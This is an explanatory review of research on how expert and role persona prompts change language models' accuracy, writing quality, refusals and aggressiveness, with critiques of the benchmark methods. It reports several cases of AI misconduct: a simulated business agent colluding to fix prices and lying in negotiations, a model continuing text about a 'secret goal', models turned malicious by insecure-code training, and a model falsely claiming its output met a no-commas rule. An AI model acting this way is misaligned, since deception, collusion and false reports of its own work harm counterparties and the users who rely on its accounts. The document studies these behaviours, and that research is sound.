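# How expert and role personas change language-model capability and aggressiveness

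## What a persona prompt is and why it might change ability and conduct

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who to be, such as "You are an expert in law" or "You are a stubborn negotiator". Users began writing such prompts soon after the release of ChatGPT, mostly in the hope of better answers, and researchers now use them to make models play bargainers, generals and heads of state. But a person's job and character shape conduct as well as knowledge, so an instruction that makes a model answer like a strategist might also make it bluff more, bargain harder or use force sooner.

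Developers' advice about persona prompts has become more modest. As late as November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised that a well-chosen role would bring "enhanced accuracy" in work such as legal analysis. A year later, its *Prompting best practices* recommends a role only to focus the model's "behavior and tone".

### How the instruction reaches the model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes in its guide *Chat templates* how software turns a conversation into one such sequence. The software stores the chat as a list of messages, each labeled with its source, and joins them using special tokens to mark where each speaker starts or stops. For many models, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from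 there.

The system prompt usually comes first in that sequence. The application's developer uses it to specify how the model should act, and the user often never sees it. The user prompt is what the user types. A persona can go in either prompt. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model replies in pirate dialect, but it still correctly says that helicopters are for flying and the answer is none.

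Both prompts arrive as tokens in the same stream, so any difference in their authority has to come from training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the application builder's messages "developer" messages, which outrank the user's when the two conflict. (Most researchers use "system prompt" for both.) Guidelines rank lowest, and context can override them without an explicit request. In OpenAI's example, a user's request for realistic pirate speech lifts the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentioned swearing.

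So OpenAI intends a persona to bring some traits that nobody specified, but not dishonesty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. The company acknowledges that its models do not fully meet this target.

### From many writers to one assistant

A persona prompt may change more than a model's voice because of how developers train these models. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict human-written text such as books, news, code and forum arguments. What comes next in a text depends partly on who is writing. A sentence about chest pain continues differently in a cardiology journal than on a message board, so a model that can tell the two apart predicts both better. "You are a cardiologist" at the top of a prompt gives the model the same kind of clue about the writer.

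In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, turn this into a general account of AI assistants. They credit the underlying idea to several earlier writers. They point out that a model fresh from pretraining can already serve as a crude assistant if someone writes a dialogue between a user and a character named "Assistant" and the model fills in the Assistant's lines. One early team began the prompt with fourteen sample conversations showing a helpful Assistant, and the model continued in the same way. Post-training, the later stage, adjusts the model so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. On this account, post-training refines one character but keeps the underlying mechanism the model uses to play characters.

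The full text of *The persona selection model* also puts the idea in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over personas, which includes many guesses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example, an input *x* with a desired output *y*, then works as evidence. Guesses under which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight and the others lose it. If *z* stands for a possible persona, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

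$$P(z \mid x, y) \propto P(z)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Post-training narrows the distribution over possible speakers but doesn't reduce it to a single one, so later text can still shift it. A persona prompt would do this by adding evidence about who is speaking.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from model behaviour. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with private reasoning about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with making paperclips, the standard goal of runaway machines in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal. There is also evidence from models' internal activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default character to a single direction in these activations, and finds that deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations push the model away from the Assistant end. According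 to Marks and colleagues, the same axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that simple classifiers can detect emotional content in the activations of both pretrained and post-trained models. These findings support the claim that post-training reuses material from pretraining, but they don't show whether a persona prompt improves answers.

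Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, describes two uncertainties about the theory. The first is how much of a model's behaviour it explains, since post-training might also create goals that belong to no character. The second is whether it will hold as post-training grows. One experiment shows why the doubt is reasonable. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the version without post-training typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. If that happens in role-play too, a model told to be a general may keep some of the Assistant's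 preferences.

### Two hypotheses

Two predictions follow from this picture, and they can succeed or fail independently.

According to the *elicitation hypothesis*, naming an expert in the prompt draws out knowledge that the model's default answer leaves unused. Marks and colleagues note that pretrained models can write high-quality code but often don't, because good code is not always the most likely continuation. A character can also lack knowledge that the model contains. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If the default Assistant were a little like Bob, a more knowledgeable character would give better answers.

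There is a ceiling on this. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits the effect of a persona into two parts:

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q_\theta(z \mid x, p)\, P_\theta(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

Here *x* is the task, *p* is the persona prompt and *τ* is the resulting behaviour. The term *q* describes selection, which is how the model settles on a character *z* given the task and the prompt, and *P* describes realization, which is what the model then produces as that character. An expert prompt acts on selection and adds nothing to what the model has learned, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C cannot write a chemist who knows the right temperature. Post-training has already pushed the Assistant towards knowledgeable answers, so on many questions an expert prompt may have little left to improve.

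The hypothesis gains support if the same model answers the same questions correctly more often with the persona of an expert in the relevant field than with no persona, and if personas of experts in unrelated fields do not bring the same gain. Flat or falling accuracy would be evidence against it, and so would finding that any persona at all produces the improvement. Longer or more confident answers with the same errors do not count as support.

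The *association hypothesis* holds that when a prompt names a very able agent, the model also takes on traits that human writers tend to give such agents, such as ruthlessness. This is possible under the persona selection model, which holds that a model infers a whole character from a few clues. In the best-known example, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models went on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is more likely than others to be malicious, so the model learns the malice along with the bad code.

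That result is weaker support than it looks, because it concerns training, and a single sentence in a prompt is a much weaker intervention. However, Marks and colleagues also cite work in which prompts and training changed the same internal representations of traits such as "evil". The inference in the insecure-code case also ran from bad work to bad character, so if writers mostly pair skill with decency, naming an expert should make a model gentler. The persona selection model does not by itself predict the direction of the effect, which depends on whether human-written text links competence with ruthlessness.

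If the association hypothesis is right, a prompt that mentions only skill should raise the rate of threats, lies or attacks above the no-persona rate when the task and goal are held fixed. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if the rate stayed level or dropped, or if aggression rose only when the prompt named an aggressive temperament.

### Skill, temperament and goals

Testing the association hypothesis requires separating two kinds of persona prompt. An expert persona names skill or knowledge in the field of the task, as in "You are an expert in contract law". A disposition persona names a temperament or moral outlook, such as pacifist, hawk or warm negotiator. When a model with a hawk persona starts a war, it has followed its instructions, so the result doesn't show which other traits the model associates with skill. Job titles are hard to classify because they can imply both skill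 and disposition. "General" implies training in strategy, and it may also imply a readiness to use force.

The outcomes also need careful definition. Competence is the ability to achieve what one sets out to do. Ruthlessness is readiness to harm, coerce or deceive others when that serves one's goal. Dominance is assertive pressure to get one's own way, and it need not involve harm or deceit, as when a negotiator holds firm on price without lying. Ruthlessness does not guarantee competence, since a bully can threaten everyone and gain nothing. Experiments that record only who won, or only how many threats a model made, cannot distinguish these three. In games of conquest, attacking is often the winning move, so a model that attacks more may just be playing better.

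A goal can lead a model to act ruthlessly even without a persona. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize profit while running a business, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. If a prompt reads "You are a world-class trader. Maximize your profit", and the model then lies, the second sentence alone may have caused the lying.

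### What a fair test needs

Anthropic's older guidance includes examples that don't isolate the effect of a role, because the prompts being compared also differ in other ways. One prompt is a request to analyze the risks in a software contract. The other adds "You are the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company", and the model gives a far sharper reply, recommending that the company reject three clauses and refuse to sign. But the second prompt also includes a request for a professional opinion and the detail that the software will run the company's core data infrastructure. In a companion example, the prompt that casts the model as a chief financial officer also mentions investors who want "aggressive growth".

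The remedy begins with a no-persona baseline, in which the same model does the same task without the persona. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, show how much work this takes. They started with real conversations in which users had given a model a role, separated the role from the request, and rewrote each case in two versions, one with the role and one without, keeping the content, length and output requirements the same. They discarded cases where traces of the role remained in the role-free version or where the task made no sense without it. Only the opening turn is a clean comparison, because a second model then played the user and reacted to the replies it received, so the two versions of each conversation diverged.

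Many earlier experiments had less to compare against. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that several had no baseline without a persona. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models. Their own measure is a subtraction. If *M*(*p*, *T*) is the score on task *T* under persona *p*, and ∅ stands for no persona, then

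$$\mathrm{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

A positive value does not show that expertise was the cause, because any added sentence can change a model's output. Researchers therefore also test irrelevant personas. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours, which have no bearing on a mathematics problem. Scores still changed, falling by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Those cases use the most harmful persona in each group, which exaggerates the typical effect, but a regression across the personas also showed a significant average drop. A change of a point or two in accuracy from an expert prompt has to be compared with the changes that irrelevant personas cause.

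An expert persona from the wrong field is a stricter control because it keeps the phrase "You are an expert in" and changes only the subject. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, for example, gave logic puzzles to an expert in hunting. If the hunting expert does as well as the logic expert, the gain came from the word "expert" or from the form of the sentence. The equivalent control for the association hypothesis would be a persona highly skilled in a peaceful trade, placed in the same negotiation or crisis.

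A test also needs several wordings of each persona, since one phrase may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to its meaning. For a single history question, Luz de Araujo and colleagues could call the model an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilization. The test needs repeated runs too, because models usually pick their words partly at random, and in a simulated crisis one early threat can change every later move. A single run in which a "general" starts a war is therefore weak evidence about the persona's effect.

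## Expert personas on questions with checkable answers

Questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions, give the cleanest test of the elicitation hypothesis because a grader only compares the model's final answer with the correct one. Early enthusiasm for expert personas was based partly on less strict tests.

### Early reports of gains

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of expert personas. They showed GPT-3.5 three instructions, each paired with a description of the ideal person to carry it out, and had it write a description for each of 52,000 other instructions. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it described a physicist who specializes in atomic structure. GPT-3.5 then answered each instruction with the matching description in its prompt. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, compared 500 pairs of answers.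 It preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the answer written without a persona 23% of the time.

The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and nobody checked whether more of them were correct. The paragraph about the physicist also mentioned protons, neutrons, electron shells and the nuclear forces, which is close to an outline of a good answer. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested the method by measuring accuracy on reasoning benchmarks and found an average improvement of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = .21). The two results are compatible, since a judge can prefer an answer that is no more correct.

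*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) found that models did better when they impersonated an expert in the question's field than when they impersonated an expert in another field. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues list it among the papers that didn't also test models without a persona. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the matching persona helped or the mismatched one hurt.

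*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) included a baseline, and role-play beat it on most of twelve benchmarks. Role-play also beat the standard trick of adding "Let's think step by step" on most of them. The paper's explanation is that the role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning, which has little to do with expertise. For a task about coin flips, for example, the role was a coin, which has no expert knowledge. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink in models that already write out their reasoning without being prompted.

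The conclusion of the largest early survey of roles changed between versions. In *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tried 162 roles, from lawyer and software engineer to friend and mother, on multiple-choice exam questions from the large MMLU collection. They first tested three models on 2,457 questions and reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over a prompt with no role. Every category of role, including family members, brought such a gain, so an unusually weak baseline seems a likelier cause than expertise. In the 2024 revision, they tested nine models on 2,410 questions, and no role did significantly better than no persona. Roles from the same field as the question beat roles from other fields by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

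*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) found a similar result with seven models and a different list of 162 personas. The study added 30 variations on "helpful assistant" as a control for wording, plus a prompt with no persona, and ranked all 193 by accuracy on MMLU. The no-persona prompt ranked first overall. On psychology questions, the psychologist persona ranked first and the no-persona prompt third. On law questions, the better of two law personas beat the no-persona prompt, but the two personas' average rank was worse than that prompt's. On health questions, the no-persona prompt ranked first and the eleven medical personas averaged about 59th. Those personas included a veterinarian and an optometrist, so the group only loosely matched the questions. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences in accuracy, which can be tiny between neighbouring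 ranks.

By 2024, then, the evidence suggested that the right expert usually beats the wrong one and often fails to beat nobody at all.

### Nine models on 27 tasks

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested names and favourite colours as irrelevant personas as part of a much larger experiment, published in August 2025. They ran nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions in 27 tasks. The tasks included school and competition mathematics, professional-level exam questions, logic puzzles, and questions that can lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions. The models ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison.

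Some of the expert personas were static, with one description for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". Others were dynamic, with Gemma-2-27B generating descriptions of a broad, a focused and a niche expert for each question. For a question about the remainder of a long sum, these might be experts in math, number theory and modular arithmetic.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored the results with three measures. *Expertise advantage* is the subtraction Adv(*p*, *T*) with an expert in the field of the task as the persona *p*. To take an invented example, if a model answers 62% of law questions correctly without a persona and 64% as an expert in law, then

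$$\mathrm{Adv}(\text{law expert}, \text{law}) = 64 - 62 = +2 \text{ points}$$

They argue that this number should never be negative but can be zero, since a good model should do its best without being told it is an expert.

*Robustness* concerns personas that should make no difference. For a set $I_T$ of personas that are irrelevant to task *T*, it is the result for the worst of them:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(I_T, T) = \min_{p \in I_T} \mathrm{Adv}(p, T)$$

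Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same model scores 63%, 61% and 55% under three different names. The advantages are +1, −1 and −7 points, so robustness is −7, compared with an ideal value of zero.

*Fidelity* asks whether personas finish in the order that their descriptions imply, for example whether a college graduate beats someone who left after primary school. The measure is Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of personas. If *C* pairs finish in the expected order, *D* pairs finish in reverse and there are *n* personas without ties, then

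$$\mathrm{Fid} = \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If personas with primary, middle, high school and college education scored 50%, 54%, 53% and 58%, five of the six pairs would be in order and one would be reversed, so τ would be (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Because it uses only the order, scores of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% would also give a τ of 1. To avoid reading too much into such small gaps, Luz de Araujo and colleagues resampled the responses 10,000 times and kept only the τ values that were reliably different from zero.

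Depending on the model and the kind of expert, between 78% and 100% of tasks showed either a gain or no significant change, though tasks with no significant change can make up most of that percentage. Llama-3.1-70B had the best record. Its dynamic experts never did significant harm, and its focused experts brought a significant gain on 37% of tasks. The 78% came from Gemma-2-27B as a niche expert, which did significantly worse on six of the 27 tasks and significantly better on three. At the 5% threshold used here, about one task in 27 would look significant even if the persona had no effect, so both the gains and the losses are too frequent to be chance.

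Across all models, focused and niche experts produced significant average gains. Static and broad experts, the kind that most users write, had small positive effects that were not significant. This could support the elicitation hypothesis, provided the expert is specific, but a simpler explanation is that a specific persona indicates what kind of question the model is facing. In the examples that Gemma-2-27B received as a guide, a puzzle about a growing pizza came with "an expert in computing the area of a circle". Another question contained a passage that conflicted with real-world facts, and its niche expert was skilled at applying such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction about how to answer. The experiment had no control that gave the same hint without the expert, as in "This question is about modular arithmetic".

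The fidelity results also show no reliable difference on most tasks between experts in the right field, a neighbouring field and an unrelated one. A regression over all models and tasks estimated a benefit of 0.2 percentage points for each step closer to the right field, and 0.8 points for each step from broad to niche expertise. Both effects are statistically significant but so small that few users would notice them.

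Irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or colour, did more visible damage. The worst of them changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and in the most extreme cases lowered it by almost 30 points. Larger models were no more robust than small ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the model that irrelevant attributes should not influence its reasoning, having it answer without a persona and then revise in character, and combining the two. These methods reduced the damage in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters while preserving whatever advantage the expert personas had, but mostly made matters worse in the smaller models.

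The effect also depended on the subject of the question. Expert personas helped or made no difference in history and on questions where a passage contradicts what the model has learned, but they did harm or made no difference in physics and engineering. Another paper, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), reports lower accuracy with expert personas in all four subject groups of MMLU. Summarizing the literature in November 2026, Ji and colleagues describe the effects on benchmark accuracy as small, varied and hard to predict.

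### Personas of low ability

If a model treats a persona as information about what the speaker knows, an uneducated persona should lower the model's score even when an expert persona cannot raise it.

Models sometimes answer more accurately when given a more educated persona. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's MMLU results, accuracy averaged across models rose with each step in the persona's education, up to graduate level. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the largest Llama and Gemma models' scores rose with the persona's education on 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller models in those families and all the Qwen models mostly showed no reliable pattern.

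But the drop is much smaller than a faithful imitation would produce. Across all the models, each step up in education raised scores by 0.7 points, so the five steps from "uneducated" to "graduate level" add about 3.5 points. A real person with a primary school education would do little better than guessing on professional-level law or chemistry questions. The models seem to process the persona but still use most of their knowledge to answer.

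Other personas can lower scores much further. The widest gap that Luz de Araujo and Roth measured was 38.56 points, for GPT-3.5 on questions about common misconceptions. The best persona was an asexual person and the worst was a person with a fascist ideology. Neither description concerns general knowledge, although a fascist character might well endorse some of the false beliefs in the test. Models also refused to play the fascist more often than any other ideological persona, and a refusal can't score as a correct answer. GPT-4 varied much less. Averaged over three sets of questions, its best and worst personas were only 4.58 points apart.

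Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *MeshHeal*. They were building networks of cooperating language models in which each model was supposed to have different abilities. Researchers often create such differences with system prompts, so they checked whether the prompts worked. They assigned each model certain abilities and gave it reasoning tasks that fell inside or outside them. One version of the prompt made no claim about the model's other abilities, and the other described the model as unreliable at them. If the model followed the description, its accuracy should drop on tasks outside its assigned abilities and hold steady on tasks inside them.

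| Model | Accuracy outside assigned abilities | Accuracy inside assigned abilities | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81.2% → 77.5% | 80.0% → 79.2% | 2.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.1% → 75.0% | 78.3% → 76.7% | 1.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.4% → 67.5% | 70.8% → 66.7% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.9% → 83.1% | 82.5% → 83.3% | 4.6 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.4% → 21.9% | 55.8% → 34.2% | 5.8 points |

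The arrows run from the prompt with no claim to the prompt with a claim that the model is unreliable. The four stronger models lost 3 to 7 points on the tasks they were supposedly bad at, and three of them also lost a little on the tasks they were supposedly good at. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, which lost more than 20 points even on the tasks within its assigned abilities. On the other tasks, it fell to the level of Llama-3.2-1B, a far weaker model that Chen and colleagues ran for reference. The instruction made it worse overall without giving it the intended strengths and weaknesses.

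The test was small, with five questions for each type of task under each of four assignments. Each question ran twice, but at temperature zero the second run adds little. The wording was also mild, since "unreliable" is not an instruction to fail, and someone who is poor at arithmetic still tries to get the sum right. The result still fits the account of post-training in *The persona selection model*. If post-training rewards correct answers under many different prompts, the model may keep answering correctly even when it plays a character who should get the question wrong.

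Behaviour that depends less on stored knowledge may be easier to shift. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* had models play people of different ages in a two-armed bandit, a game of repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs. The models reproduced how exploration changes as people grow up. Models apparently adopt a character's style of choosing more readily than its ignorance, which matters for bargaining and war games, where researchers mostly measure style of play.

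### Choosing the best persona afterwards

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim for expert personas, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined eight expert roles, from mathematician to polymath, with a request to think step by step, and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose by as much as 44 points. They also report that unconventional roles lowered performance, as the elicitation hypothesis would predict.

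The 44-point gain came from Gemma3-12b on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer choices. The model scored 21% to 23% without a role, hardly better than guessing, and 67% with one. But it solved about 86% of the grade-school problems in another benchmark, GSM8K, without a role, so it could probably already do algebra. The plain prompts more likely produced hasty answers, or answers in a form that the scoring software misread. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the same model fell from 85% with the plain prompt to 51% with a role. Swings this large in both directions are easier to explain by format than by knowledge. Some of the other gains start from a sensible baseline. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 72% to 80% on AQuA-RAT, while its score on GSM8K hardly moved.

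A separate problem is that Khan and colleagues chose the roles using the same test questions they then used to measure how well the roles worked. For the OpenAI models, they ran all eight roles on GPT-4o-mini and used the most effective one for each benchmark on the larger models. They also ran every role on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

Such a choice overstates the benefit even when no persona has any effect. A measured score is the true accuracy plus some luck, because a small change in wording tips a few borderline questions one way or the other. If *K* personas all have the same true accuracy *a*, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the luck of persona *k*, the winner's expected score is

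$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{k}\,(a + \varepsilon_k)\right] > a$$

whenever the luck varies between personas. Take an invented case with eight useless personas, a true accuracy of 70% and 250 questions. If the luck were independent for each persona, a typical score would miss the truth by about 3 points, and the best of the eight would average about 74%. Someone who reported only the winner would announce a 4-point gain from nothing. Real personas answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it always runs in the same direction.

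In a second version of Khan and colleagues' method, each model named a suitable role for itself after reading a description of the benchmark, without seeing any scores. On AQuA-RAT, all three GPT-4.1 models scored 1 to 2 points above their better baseline with roles from the fixed list, but 5 to 12 points below it with roles they named themselves. The two versions used different roles as well as different ways of choosing them, so the selection method may not explain the whole difference.

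The same bias affects the robustness measure in reverse, because the worst of twelve names will usually score below the baseline even if names have no real effect.

Choosing a different winner for every question inflates the result further. Imagine a four-option question that the model can only guess at, so that each persona has a 25% chance of being right. If ten personas guessed independently, the chance that at least one of them is right would be

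$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

If a researcher counted only the best persona's answer to each such question, the model would score 94% on material it knows nothing about. Zheng and colleagues calculated this kind of score from their 162 roles and found a large improvement over using no persona. They correctly called it an upper bound, because picking the best role for each question requires knowing the answer.

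They then tried to capture some of that improvement with rules for choosing a role, which they developed on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest. One rule took the role that had done best on the training questions, another took the role most similar in meaning to the question, and a third used a classifier trained to predict which roles would succeed. Most of these rules did only slightly better than picking one of the 162 roles at random, and for the Qwen model they did worse.

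## How expert personas change recall, form and depth in written answers

Most people who type "You are an expert" want a written answer, such as an email, a plan or an explanation. These answers can become better organized, better suited to the reader or more thorough, and multiple-choice tests don't measure those improvements. Written answers are also harder to grade. Most researchers who study them rely on an LLM judge, which may give higher scores to a persona that makes a model sound like an expert without making it more capable.

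### Better form, worse recall

In March 2026, Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested the same models on both kinds of task in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They used six open models, five of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and twelve personas. Eight were experts, one for each category of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part writing and problem-solving tasks. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths. The shortest for mathematics was "You are a mathematician", while the longest was about 150 tokens long and described someone who double-checks every operation. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10.

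Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, long personas raised scores by 0.65 points for extraction (pulling specified facts out of a text), 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. They lowered them by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

Asked to write an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report, the model without a persona wrote a couple of plain sentences and scored 7. With the writer persona, it added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points, and scored 9. Asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B without a persona subtracted the single losing outcome and correctly gave 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it counted nine losing outcomes and scored 1.5. The long version of that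 persona includes the sentence "Accuracy is your highest value", but an instruction to be accurate is no substitute for counting the outcomes correctly.

The safety monitor persona had the largest effect on conduct. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, the long version raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The safety monitor is a disposition persona more than an expert one, and its long description includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so the extra refusals are mostly the model following instructions. The short version, "You are a safety monitor", is more informative because it contains no such instruction and still raised refusals by 8.9 points. That is only seven more refusals, however, because the test had 79 prompts. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so a model that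 refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Does post-training explain the pattern?

Hu and colleagues explain these results by when in training a model learns each ability. They attribute factual recall to pretraining, and instruction-following, tone, formatting and refusals to post-training. A persona prompt is an instruction, so it strengthens the behaviors learned in post-training. They suggest that it also pushes the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. The effect of length fits this account, since the longest personas reduced MMLU accuracy the most and brought the largest gains in safety and on the MT-Bench categories that improved.

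Hu and colleagues' division of tasks into those that depend on pretraining and those that depend on post-training is less convincing. They list reasoning without examples among the abilities that come from pretraining, yet they credit the gain in the reasoning category to post-training, because good answers there have a clear structure. Science questions depend on remembered facts at least as much as humanities questions do, but performance improved on science and fell on humanities. An account that assigns each task to a training stage after the results are known can fit almost any results.

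The MT-Bench changes are also small compared with the noise, because each category has only ten tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, with published uncertainties of 0.58 and 1.0 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Mistral-7B's results are a bigger problem for the theory, because with matching experts it did worse in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, and its average dropped from 8.74 to 7.16. It lost more on MT-Bench than any other model in Hu and colleagues' detailed results, even though it has no default system prompt and they argue that personas should matter less in models with less training on system prompts.

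The evidence on recall has a different weakness, because the MMLU scores came from letter probabilities instead of written answers. The researchers showed each model five solved examples and a question, then took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as its answer. A persona could shift these probabilities without affecting recall. Something like this probably happened to Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy in social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Even a total loss of recall would have lowered accuracy only to about 25%, the rate expected from random guessing.

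The persona in that case was a helpful assistant rather than a social scientist, because Hu and colleagues had no expert for two of the four MMLU subject groups, social science and a miscellaneous group. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was the same with and without a persona in science and the humanities, which had matching experts. All of the model's loss came from the two groups that used the helpful assistant. So the experiment shows that text placed before a multiple-choice question can lower the score, but it is weak evidence that telling a model to act as an expert impairs its memory.

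Two of the six models were reasoning-distilled, meaning their developers had trained them to imitate the long worked solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Every persona, whatever its field, raised these models' average score on reasoning, coding and science, the subjects that made up most of the distillation data. Hu and colleagues conclude that any long, structured text triggers the reasoning habits the models learned from distillation. The refusal results are consistent with this, since distillation had removed the models' safety training and they refused almost nothing with or without a persona.

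This supports the idea that a persona can only amplify abilities that remain after training. But it counts against the elicitation hypothesis, because a humanities scholar persona that helps with code is not drawing out a programmer's knowledge. It also complicates the claim about recall, since coding is one of the abilities that personas are supposed to damage. The overall benefit was slight. Matching expert personas moved one model's MT-Bench average from 6.51 to 6.73 and the other's from 6.78 to 6.73, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points in the first and 18 in the second. A control prompt of the same length without a character would show whether the persona contributed anything.

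Hu and colleagues used their findings to build PRISM, in which a model compares its answers with and without personas, trains a small add-on to imitate the persona answers judged better, and learns when to use it. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised their combined score from 71.8 to 73.5 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. Prompting with the matching expert alone gave 72.2.

### The same request with and without a role

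The paired study by Ji and colleagues is closer to ordinary use because its requests come from two public collections of real conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat. Each pair has one request with a role and one without. In one pair, both requests ask for Python code to detect and predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, but only one includes the phrase "as a data scientist".

Ji and colleagues added the same one to three requirements to both versions, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase, and used software to check whether the answer met them. For everything else they used an LLM judge, Qwen3.5-397B. For each quality, a model first wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions based on the role-free request, and the judge then applied the same questions to both answers. The questions on expert depth, for example, ask whether an answer sets priorities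 and notices trade-offs and unusual cases. If an answer passes a share *r* of the questions, its score is

$$s = 1 + 4r$$

The published changes are differences in *s* divided by five, the top of the scale. Depth in Qwen3.5-4B rose by 0.99, which is reported as 19.8 points. But *s* can vary by only four, so the model passed about 25 percentage points more of the questions.

| Model | Instruction-following | Expert depth | Procedural completeness | Avoiding unsupported detail |
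|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.1 | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 |

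Each number is the change in points when the request includes the role. Instruction-following is the share of requests in which the model met every added requirement.

All eight models followed instructions less reliably when given a role, by 17 to 30 points. In one case, a user asked for a regular expression (a text-search pattern) to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German documents, and forbade commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, a breakdown and a usage note, which contained four commas, and said that the pattern had none, as instructed. Compliance fell most for requirements that apply to the whole text, such as forbidden words and length limits, and less for titles and section labels.

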